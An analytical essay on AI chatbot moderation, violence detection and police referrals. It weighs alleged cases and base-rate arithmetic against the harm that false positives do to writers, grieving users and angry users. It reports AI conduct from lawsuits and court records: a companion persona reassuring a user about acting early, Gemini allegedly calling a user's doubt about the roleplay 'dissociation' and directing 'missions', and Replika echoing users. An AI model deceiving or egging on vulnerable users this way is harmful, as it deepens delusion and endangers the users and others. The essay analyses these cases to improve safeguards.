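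A guard model that graded replies one at a time would have had trouble recognizing the danger here. "Your purpose is to live" looks safe on its own. The reassurance about timing looks dangerous only if you know what he was planning, which he had told Sarai five days earlier.

### Gavalas: when the user asks whether it is roleplay

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, Jonathan first used the Gemini chatbot for ordinary tasks such as writing help. His father alleges that over about two months the conversations led Jonathan into danger, ending in four days of "violent missions" and his suicide. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that one alleged mission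 was to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. According to the complaint, he abandoned it when a truck he was waiting for didn't arrive.

These are allegations, and complaints tend to quote the messages that best support them. If they are accurate, a persona was central. According to IBTimes UK, Jonathan named the chatbot Xia, and it addressed him as a partner would. When he asked directly whether they were roleplaying, Gemini allegedly answered that his doubt was a symptom of dissociation, a state in which people feel detached from reality.

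Chail had tested his persona in a similar way. On December 18 he suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and Sarai replied that it was a robot "through and through". A day later, it described their love as real. People writing fiction don't usually need to ask a character whether the story is invented. When a user asks this sincerely in the middle of a violent plot, the chatbot should drop the persona and answer plainly, and a reviewer should probably read further. The question would be weak evidence of violent intent, but fairly good evidence that the user may not know the story is invented, which fiction services usually take for granted.

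The alleged roles of the user and chatbot also differ from those in the other cases. Jonathan's father attributes the missions to Gemini, so a reviewer searching Jonathan's messages for a plan might have found mostly questions and agreement. A guard model that labels the chatbot's replies would be more likely to catch such a case. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v. Google LLC* lists claims of negligence and defective design, which likewise concern how Google built and maintained Gemini more than what its user intended.

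### Espírito Santo: an arrest before anything happened

The Brazilian case is one of two that OpenAI cited as evidence that its referrals help. According to the police account in Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026), a 36-year-old man from rural Espírito Santo had allegedly used ChatGPT as a kind of diary, in which he planned to have his eight-year-old son killed so that he could stop paying child support. The police also reported messages about attacking schools, churches and public officials.

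OpenAI sent the information to the FBI, and it reached the state police through Brazil's justice ministry on June 16. The messages gave June 20 as the planned date of the killing, and officers arrested the man on June 19 as he left work. The case is an impressive demonstration that a referral can get from a company in California to a police station in rural Brazil in time to be useful. It is a much weaker test of judgement about ambiguous chats. According to the police, the user had stated a victim, a method and a date, so the case would probably have met even OpenAI's earlier, stricter criteria.

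The man admitted using ChatGPT but denied that he meant to kill his son. The police seized his phone to check whether he had hired anyone. They were right to check, because contacting a gunman would be a step taken outside the chat. Neither Correio Braziliense nor Rijo, who described the case in November, reports what the phone contained.

According to Rijo, the conversations covered two months and the man spent 54 days in custody. He left on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Neither his release nor its conditions show whether he was guilty. The referral may have saved a child's life if he intended the killing, but if he didn't, he lost nearly two months of freedom over things he had typed to a chatbot.

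#### Half a conversation

His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission could matter a great deal, because the replies could help either side. The meaning of a message such as "yes, the 20th" depends on whether the user chose the date or agreed to a suggestion. The replies might also show that ChatGPT treated the conversation as a story, or that it urged him to get help and he carried on regardless.

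In Chail's case, a court with only his half of the conversation would not have known that the persona, Sarai, had introduced the roleplay or had reassured him about acting early. It would have had only his word that Sarai had told him to live. A company that refers a companion chat to the police should include the persona's lines and the character description, since the police can't otherwise tell who wrote which part of the plot.

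Privacy may be a reason to send the police less. They need enough to find the person and judge the danger, and two months of diary entries would contain a lot that they don't need. But leaving out the replies to the messages that prompted the arrest does very little to protect the user's privacy.

Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that police in Florida arrested a 25-year-old after OpenAI passed on his messages. He had written that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and had recorded places she often went. He was sentenced to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. The sentence is better evidence than an arrest alone that the referral was justified. But as in Brazil, the threat was explicit and the target was real, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone had to work out whether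 it was fiction.

### Cases that come to light because of how they ended

People outside the companies learned about these chats because someone died, took a crossbow to a castle, or was arrested. When similar chats end harmlessly, courts don't publish them and journalists don't ask for them. Because the known cases were selected by outcome, they are a poor guide to how dangerous such chats usually are.

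Suppose that, in June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers read *N* accounts that looked as worrying as Van Rootselaar's, and that one of those users later carried out an attack. The chance that an account like hers belonged to a future attacker would then be

P(attack | account like this) = 1 / *N*

If *N* was 10, the chance was 10%, and failing to call the police looks indefensible. If *N* was 10,000, the chance was 0.01%, and a policy of referring every such account would have sent the police after 9,999 people who were not going to attack anyone. The news coverage would be the same either way. OpenAI could estimate *N* from its own records. Counting the attacks would be harder, because the company learns about most of them the way everyone else does, if at all, and a violent user may have written under a false name.

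The cases can't show how often attackers confide in chatbots either. People discuss all four as chatbot cases because of the revealing conversations in them, so someone who planned an attack without telling a chatbot would not be included.

The company chooses whom to refer to the police, the police choose whom to arrest, and reporters choose which arrests to cover. If officers question a man and accept that he was writing a novel, the case is unlikely to make the news. An arrest also removes some of the evidence about whether it was necessary. Nobody attacked the Brazilian suspect's son on June 20, but the suspect was in custody that day, so this fits both the police's account and his own.

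The published transcripts are also selective. Plaintiffs quote the most damaging exchanges, companies quote whatever shows their safeguards working, and Hilliard quoted what was relevant to Chail's state of mind. Someone who reads only these extracts will find the danger obvious, but a reviewer had to find the same lines among everything else the user wrote that month and among other users' flagged chats.

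A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Chail's case shows that a person with a real plan may confide it to a companion persona while hiding it from his family, and the Tumbler Ridge case shows that a banned user can return unnoticed. To estimate a rate, researchers have to start with warnings and follow everyone who gave one, as Kerere and colleagues did with threats in Florida schools.

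## What false positives cost writers, grieving users and angry users

When very few users are dangerous, even an accurate detector is wrong about nearly everyone it flags. In an invented example, a service has 10 million users, and 100 of them have violent intent. A detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged users' chats and keep 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones.

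| Stage | Users with violent intent | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 72 | about 100 | 42% |

Fewer than 1% of the users the detector flags are dangerous, because the service has about 100,000 harmless users for every dangerous one. Human review raises that share to 42%, but the reviewers also dismiss 18 dangerous users the detector had caught. They have to read about 10,090 people's chats, which at 20 minutes per person is roughly two years' work for one reviewer.

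The reviewers also need evidence that the detector didn't have. If they read the same pages of a thriller and react to the same lines, they will tend to repeat its mistakes. If they kept 10% of the wrong flags instead of 1%, about 1,000 harmless users would still be flagged, and only 7% of the remaining flags would be right.

### Wrong flags over a long relationship

The 0.1% error rate in this example applies to a user's whole history, but a per-message classifier can make a new mistake with every message. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in 3,000 messages is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. The chat sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected averaged about 100 messages, so a user could reach 3,000 in about 30 sessions. Keeping the risk down to 0.1% would require an error rate of no more than about one in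 3 million messages.

In practice, errors cluster by user. A classifier that wrongly flags a writer's favourite kind of scene this week will probably do so again next week, so fewer users get wrong flags than if errors were independent, but some get many. This clustering may have occurred in Deng and colleagues' healthy group, where 13.6% of exchanges had a violence flag.

Rules that count flags are more likely to wrongly penalize long-term users unless old flags expire. At the same error rate of 0.01%, someone who sends 30,000 harmless messages over a few years will get three wrong flags on average, and has about a 58% chance of getting at least three. A service that suspended accounts after three flags would eventually suspend most of its longest-standing users. Counting flags per thousand messages would avoid this.

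### Violent thoughts among people who never act

Many harmless users will have imagined killing someone. Between 50% and 80% of university students say they have had at least one such fantasy, according to Neuroscience News' *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize*. The psychologist David Buss found higher rates, 91% of men and 84% of women, according to the Dayton Daily News. In a Swiss study cited in *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, 36% of young people had thought about taking violent revenge.

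For a reviewer reading one month of chats, one-month figures are more relevant than lifetime figures. A team led by the criminologist Manuel Eisner asked 1,465 young people in Zurich whether, in the previous 30 days, they had imagined killing someone they knew. At 17, about 25% of the boys and 13% of the girls had, the University of Cambridge reports. At 20, 14% of the men and 5.5% of the women had.

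Even if every future attacker had such thoughts in the month before the attack, the likelihood ratio among 17-year-old boys would be only 1 / 0.25, or 4. That would raise the chance of danger from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Fewer people may type such a thought to a chatbot than have it, so the ratio for a written message could be higher, but these surveys didn't measure that.

Homicidal fantasies often involve weapons. In *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, Crabb asked ordinary students to describe a recent one, and most of the fantasies included weapons such as guns, knives or clubs. Even a plan is less rare than one might hope. Bowman (2001) reports on a survey of 2,017 American pupils in which 2.6%, or 26 in every 1,000, had thought about shooting someone at school, had made a plan and had access to a gun.

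*Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* surveyed 5,726 Chinese adolescents, of whom 9.9% reported murderous thoughts, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparation and 0.6% attempts. If everyone who reported a later stage had also gone through the earlier ones, about 6% of those with murderous thoughts had made an attempt, compared with nearly half of those who had prepared. This fits threat assessors' advice to give the most weight to real-world steps.

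The last figure also casts doubt on the opening example. If 0.6% of users had violent intent, the same detector would catch 54,000 of them and wrongly flag about 9,900 others, so about 84% of its flags would be right. It is hard to believe that one pupil in 170 had attempted murder in the legal sense, and some of the answers probably describe much milder acts. But nobody knows the base rate on a companion service, and the case against acting on weak evidence depends on that rate being very low.

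Violent thoughts do provide some evidence of risk. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which mentally rehearsing aggression predicted violent behavior in ordinary samples and among offenders and psychiatric inpatients. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing the risk of violence, includes an item on such thoughts.

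According to Iowa State University, the criminologist Matt DeLisi considers most people's homicidal thoughts short-lived reactions to a dispute, but sees a problem when someone starts predicting the consequences or simulating the act. Writers do much the same when they plot a thriller, so a moderator applying this distinction could wrongly flag them.

Flags for violent thoughts would fall heavily on victims of mistreatment. Among 17-year-old boys in Zurich who reported no mistreatment in the past year, the chance of having had a violent fantasy in the past month was 56%. It was 85% for boys who reported five kinds of mistreatment and 97% for those who reported ten. For girls, the figures were 23%, 59% and 73%.

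### Writers who lose a scene or an account

A single refusal does a writer little harm. Character.AI users quoted by Ma and colleagues delete unwanted replies, edit them or swipe for new ones.

Repeatedly softening a character's replies is more of a nuisance. One user found that the chatbot forgot the plot whenever the story changed viewpoint, so every four messages the user wrote a summary reminding the character that it wasn't supposed to be nice yet. Gentler replies are about the mildest safety measure a company could take, but to this writer they would look like the chatbot forgetting the plot again.

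A ban can destroy work that exists only on the service. Writers give their characters detailed personalities and sample dialogue, then correct the replies by hand. One user returned to writing through roleplay and used it to practise dialogue. Another makes plush toys and sells each with its own Character.AI character, so a wrongful ban could leave customers unable to talk to the characters that came with their toys.

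It is unclear how many writers lose accounts over violent fiction. Ma and colleagues found that creative work was a motive in 20.28% of the posts that gave one, making it more common than violence play, but they did not count bans. The successful appeals at Anthropic suggest that large companies close some accounts by mistake, though not necessarily over fiction. A company could reduce the damage by letting banned users download their stories and characters, unless the text is dangerous.

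Withholding a few facts does less harm. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's new limits on past mass attacks cover the weapons and equipment used and how the attackers obtained them, even if that information is elsewhere online. A novelist writing about a real massacre can look these details up, but a would-be attacker can too, which limits the protection the rule provides.

### Grieving users and a voice that breaks off

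A grieving user's messages can look more like a threat than a thriller writer's do. In an invented example, a drunk driver kills Ruth's husband. She creates a companion persona with her husband's name and manner and talks to it most nights. She tells it that she wants the driver dead. She knows the driver's name and address from the court papers, and the date of the next hearing.

Checking whether the details are true is a good test for a suspicious story, but it would make Ruth look dangerous, because all of her details are true. It would do the same to a man who blames a surgeon for his mother's death and knows when the surgeon works. A reviewer has to notice that neither of them has followed anyone, bought a weapon or done anything similar.

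A longer history would probably help Ruth, because it would include the death, the funeral and evenings when she talks about something else. A short summary such as "Wants named driver dead, knows hearing date" might hurt her, because it is accurate but omits the bereavement.

There is little direct evidence about bereaved users. In Eisner's Zurich study, violent fantasies rose with mistreatment by other people but not significantly with events such as financial trouble or parental separation. A death that someone else caused is more like mistreatment than those events, so fantasies of revenge may be common after one. But the findings don't specifically address bereavement.

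Abruptly dropping a persona can also cause distress. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small who went to a beach expecting to meet a soulmate. When nobody came, she asked ChatGPT what had happened. It dropped its persona, Solara, and told her in a generic voice that nothing it had led her to expect in real life was true. Small said she felt panic, then grief and frustration. The chatbot soon returned to the Solara persona and made excuses.

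Small was not describing a bereavement, the switch may have had nothing to do with moderation, and the generic reply was the honest one. But for someone like Ruth, a safety system that interrupted her husband's voice could be at least as upsetting. If the chatbot has to leave the persona, it should explain why and not resume it a minute later.

### Angry users who treat the chat as private

Many people use companion chatbots to express feelings they hide from everyone else. Ma and colleagues found emotional regulation as a motive in 28.55% of the posts that gave one. One user was happy to express emotion "to something that will never tell anyone else".

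In September 2026, deputies detained a woman without incident at her home in Bonita Springs, Florida, after she allegedly wrote to Claude that she planned to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Anthropic's software had flagged the message, a human reviewer had judged the threat credible, and the company had told the police. She now faces a felony charge. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary.

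This may not be a false positive, because she may have meant the threat. A court has yet to decide. But neither Wilkins nor TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) mentions a weapon, an earlier threat or any preparation. TechSpot notes that Florida's law requires the threat to be made in a way that lets another person view it. Her lawyers could argue that she didn't expect anyone to see what she wrote, and that it was seen because of Anthropic's review system.

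The evidence is stronger in the case of the Florida man who threatened to kill his former girlfriend. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that an officer who read two months of his ChatGPT messages saw repeated rehearsal and planning, not just vague venting. The police then checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. Those messages show that he had acted outside the chat, which the chat alone could not have established. He pleaded guilty.

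Moderation can also harm users who are never reported. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai describes the anger that followed OpenAI's disclosure that it scans chats and passes some to the police. That anger doesn't show how many people stopped confiding in ChatGPT, but anyone who did stop lost an outlet, and OpenAI lost the chance to calm them down or notice a real plan.

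#### What filters do with counselling sessions

Chatbots would be poor at emotional support if general-purpose filters blocked ordinary talk about anger and distress. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on 258 transcripts of counselling between people. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about 90% of those flags were for "specialized advice", a category that includes medical advice and so covers much of what counsellors do.

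In one flagged transcript, a client talks about being angry and says she pushed her sister out of the way. The filters don't identify which words triggered the flag, so it may not have been this passage.

The larger problem in this study was missed harm. The three filters caught between 3% and 34% of the counsellors' toxic or inappropriate replies. Kim and colleagues trained another model for this task that caught 51%, but judging by its published scores, it also flagged about 35% of acceptable replies. The study is therefore weak evidence that filters routinely block therapeutic talk, although it suggests a more sensitive filter might.

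Even at a false-positive rate of 2% per session, a person who had one such session a week would have about a 65% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year, if flags were independent.

### Whether venting calms people down

A popular argument for leaving angry users alone is that venting gets rid of their anger. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) tested this on 600 students. Each student wrote an essay and got it back with insulting comments, supposedly from another participant. One group then hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, a second hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a third sat quietly for two minutes.

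The students then played a game in which they could blast the critic with noise. Those who had thought about the critic while punching were the angriest and most aggressive. Those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive, so doing nothing worked better than venting.

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Activities that raise the heart rate, such as jogging or hitting a bag, had an average effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

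Most of this research concerns physical activity, so it doesn't directly test talking to someone who answers. Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *AI as your ally*. They had 150 people vent about a frustrating experience once to a chatbot and once in a written journal, a week apart. Anger, frustration and fear fell more with the chatbot. According to Singapore Management University, the chatbot sessions lasted ten minutes, and the two methods didn't differ significantly for sadness or stress.

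Journaling may have been easy to beat. Bushman describes an earlier experiment in which students who wrote about their feelings for 20 minutes ended up angrier than those who wrote about something dull, such as the layout of a post office. If journaling prolonged people's anger, a chatbot could do better just by changing the subject.

In a second experiment in *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 279 people similar chatbot replies but led some to believe a human had written them. Stress and loneliness fell about equally in both groups. No group went without venting, so some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time.

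Whether a chat helps or harms may depend on the companion's reply. Vera could calm Owen by helping him see Colin's behavior differently, or by suggesting a walk and an early night. Vera could also spend an hour agreeing that Colin is a snake, which would keep Owen's attention on the person who angered him, much as the photograph on the screen did for Bushman's students. Replika supported or echoed nearly everything its simulated users wrote, which is worrying for this reason.

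None of this research shows that people who vent are likely to become violent. Bushman measured noise blasts a few minutes after an insult. To learn whether venting predicts violence, researchers would have to follow people who vent and comparable people who don't, then count the attacks by each group. Even if venting helps almost no one, it could still be useless for identifying the few people who are dangerous. If venting does make users angrier, the obvious remedy is a more calming reply, which doesn't require a company to decide that the user is a threat.

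### What each response costs when it is wrong

A company can respond to a possible threat in several ways, and the cost of a mistake varies enormously.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | A line that sounds out of character | Yes, in the next message |
| Question about intent | A few seconds and a break in the story | Yes |
| Withheld detail | Time spent finding it elsewhere | Mostly |
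| Ended chat | A lost scene, or a companion that leaves on a bad night | Partly, if the user can resume |
| Ban | The story, the character and the relationship | On appeal, if the data still exist |
| Police visit | Fear, exposure and possibly arrest | No |

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, *B* the average benefit of a response when the user is dangerous, and *C* its average cost when the user is harmless. The response does more good than harm if

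*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, equivalently, if *B* / *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*. In the opening example, the detector flags about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one, so a response has to do at least 111 times as much good in a right case as it does harm in a wrong one. After human review, the ratio only has to exceed about 1.4.

Asking all 112 people what they mean easily passes the first test, because the harmless ones lose only a few seconds each. A gentler reply or a withheld detail inconveniences them only slightly more. A ban is much harder to justify, because 111 people would lose their stories and companions to stop one dangerous user, who could open an account somewhere else.

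Police visits are even harder to justify on this evidence. Most might end with an apology, but some would go badly, and the Brazilian suspect's 54 days in custody show how serious the consequences can be. The Florida police reduced this risk by first checking on the woman the man had threatened. If she had never heard of him, or had said they were on good terms, officers would have had a reason to doubt the threat before visiting him.

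Asking about intent also gives a reviewer new evidence, even if the user lies. But the chatbot shouldn't ask too often, because a writer who has to confirm every evening that the villain is fictional will soon answer without reading the question.

### When delay could cost lives

The objection to this caution is that a wrong decision to wait can kill someone. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Jane Doe, who alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to the lawsuit, a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. She says she also reported him to OpenAI, which called her report serious but took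 no further action. If her account is accurate, the flag was correct and the reviewers were wrong to restore the account.

To see the overall harm from such mistakes in the invented example, suppose a police visit to a dangerous user prevents an attack one time in ten.

| Policy | Police visits | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone the detector flags | about 10,090 | 9 |
| Refer only those who remain after human review | about 172 | 7.2 |

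Skipping the review would prevent 1.8 more attacks but require about 9,900 more visits, or roughly 5,500 for each extra attack prevented. A victim's family might reasonably think that worthwhile, but the figure doesn't include wrongful arrests or the people who stop confiding in a chatbot because it might call the police. Officers also couldn't give 10,000 visits the attention they would give 172, so the success rate of one in ten would probably fall.

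The argument about delay is strongest when a message contains an explicit plan for the near future. In the Brazilian case, the information reached the state police only four days before the planned date. A company should review such a message first and refer it within hours if the reviewer finds it credible.

When the signs are vaguer, the chatbot can respond at once while a reviewer reads the history. It can use a calmer tone, ask a question and be cautious about practical details, none of which takes longer than an ordinary reply. If the reviewer finds that the user has been following someone, a ban or referral becomes much easier to justify.

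Lawsuits may push companies to report users sooner than the evidence warrants. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Florida has sued it over harms that include a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, TechSpot reports. A company that misses an attacker can spend years in court, while a novelist who loses a draft or a widow who loses the chatbot that speaks as her husband will probably only send a complaint.
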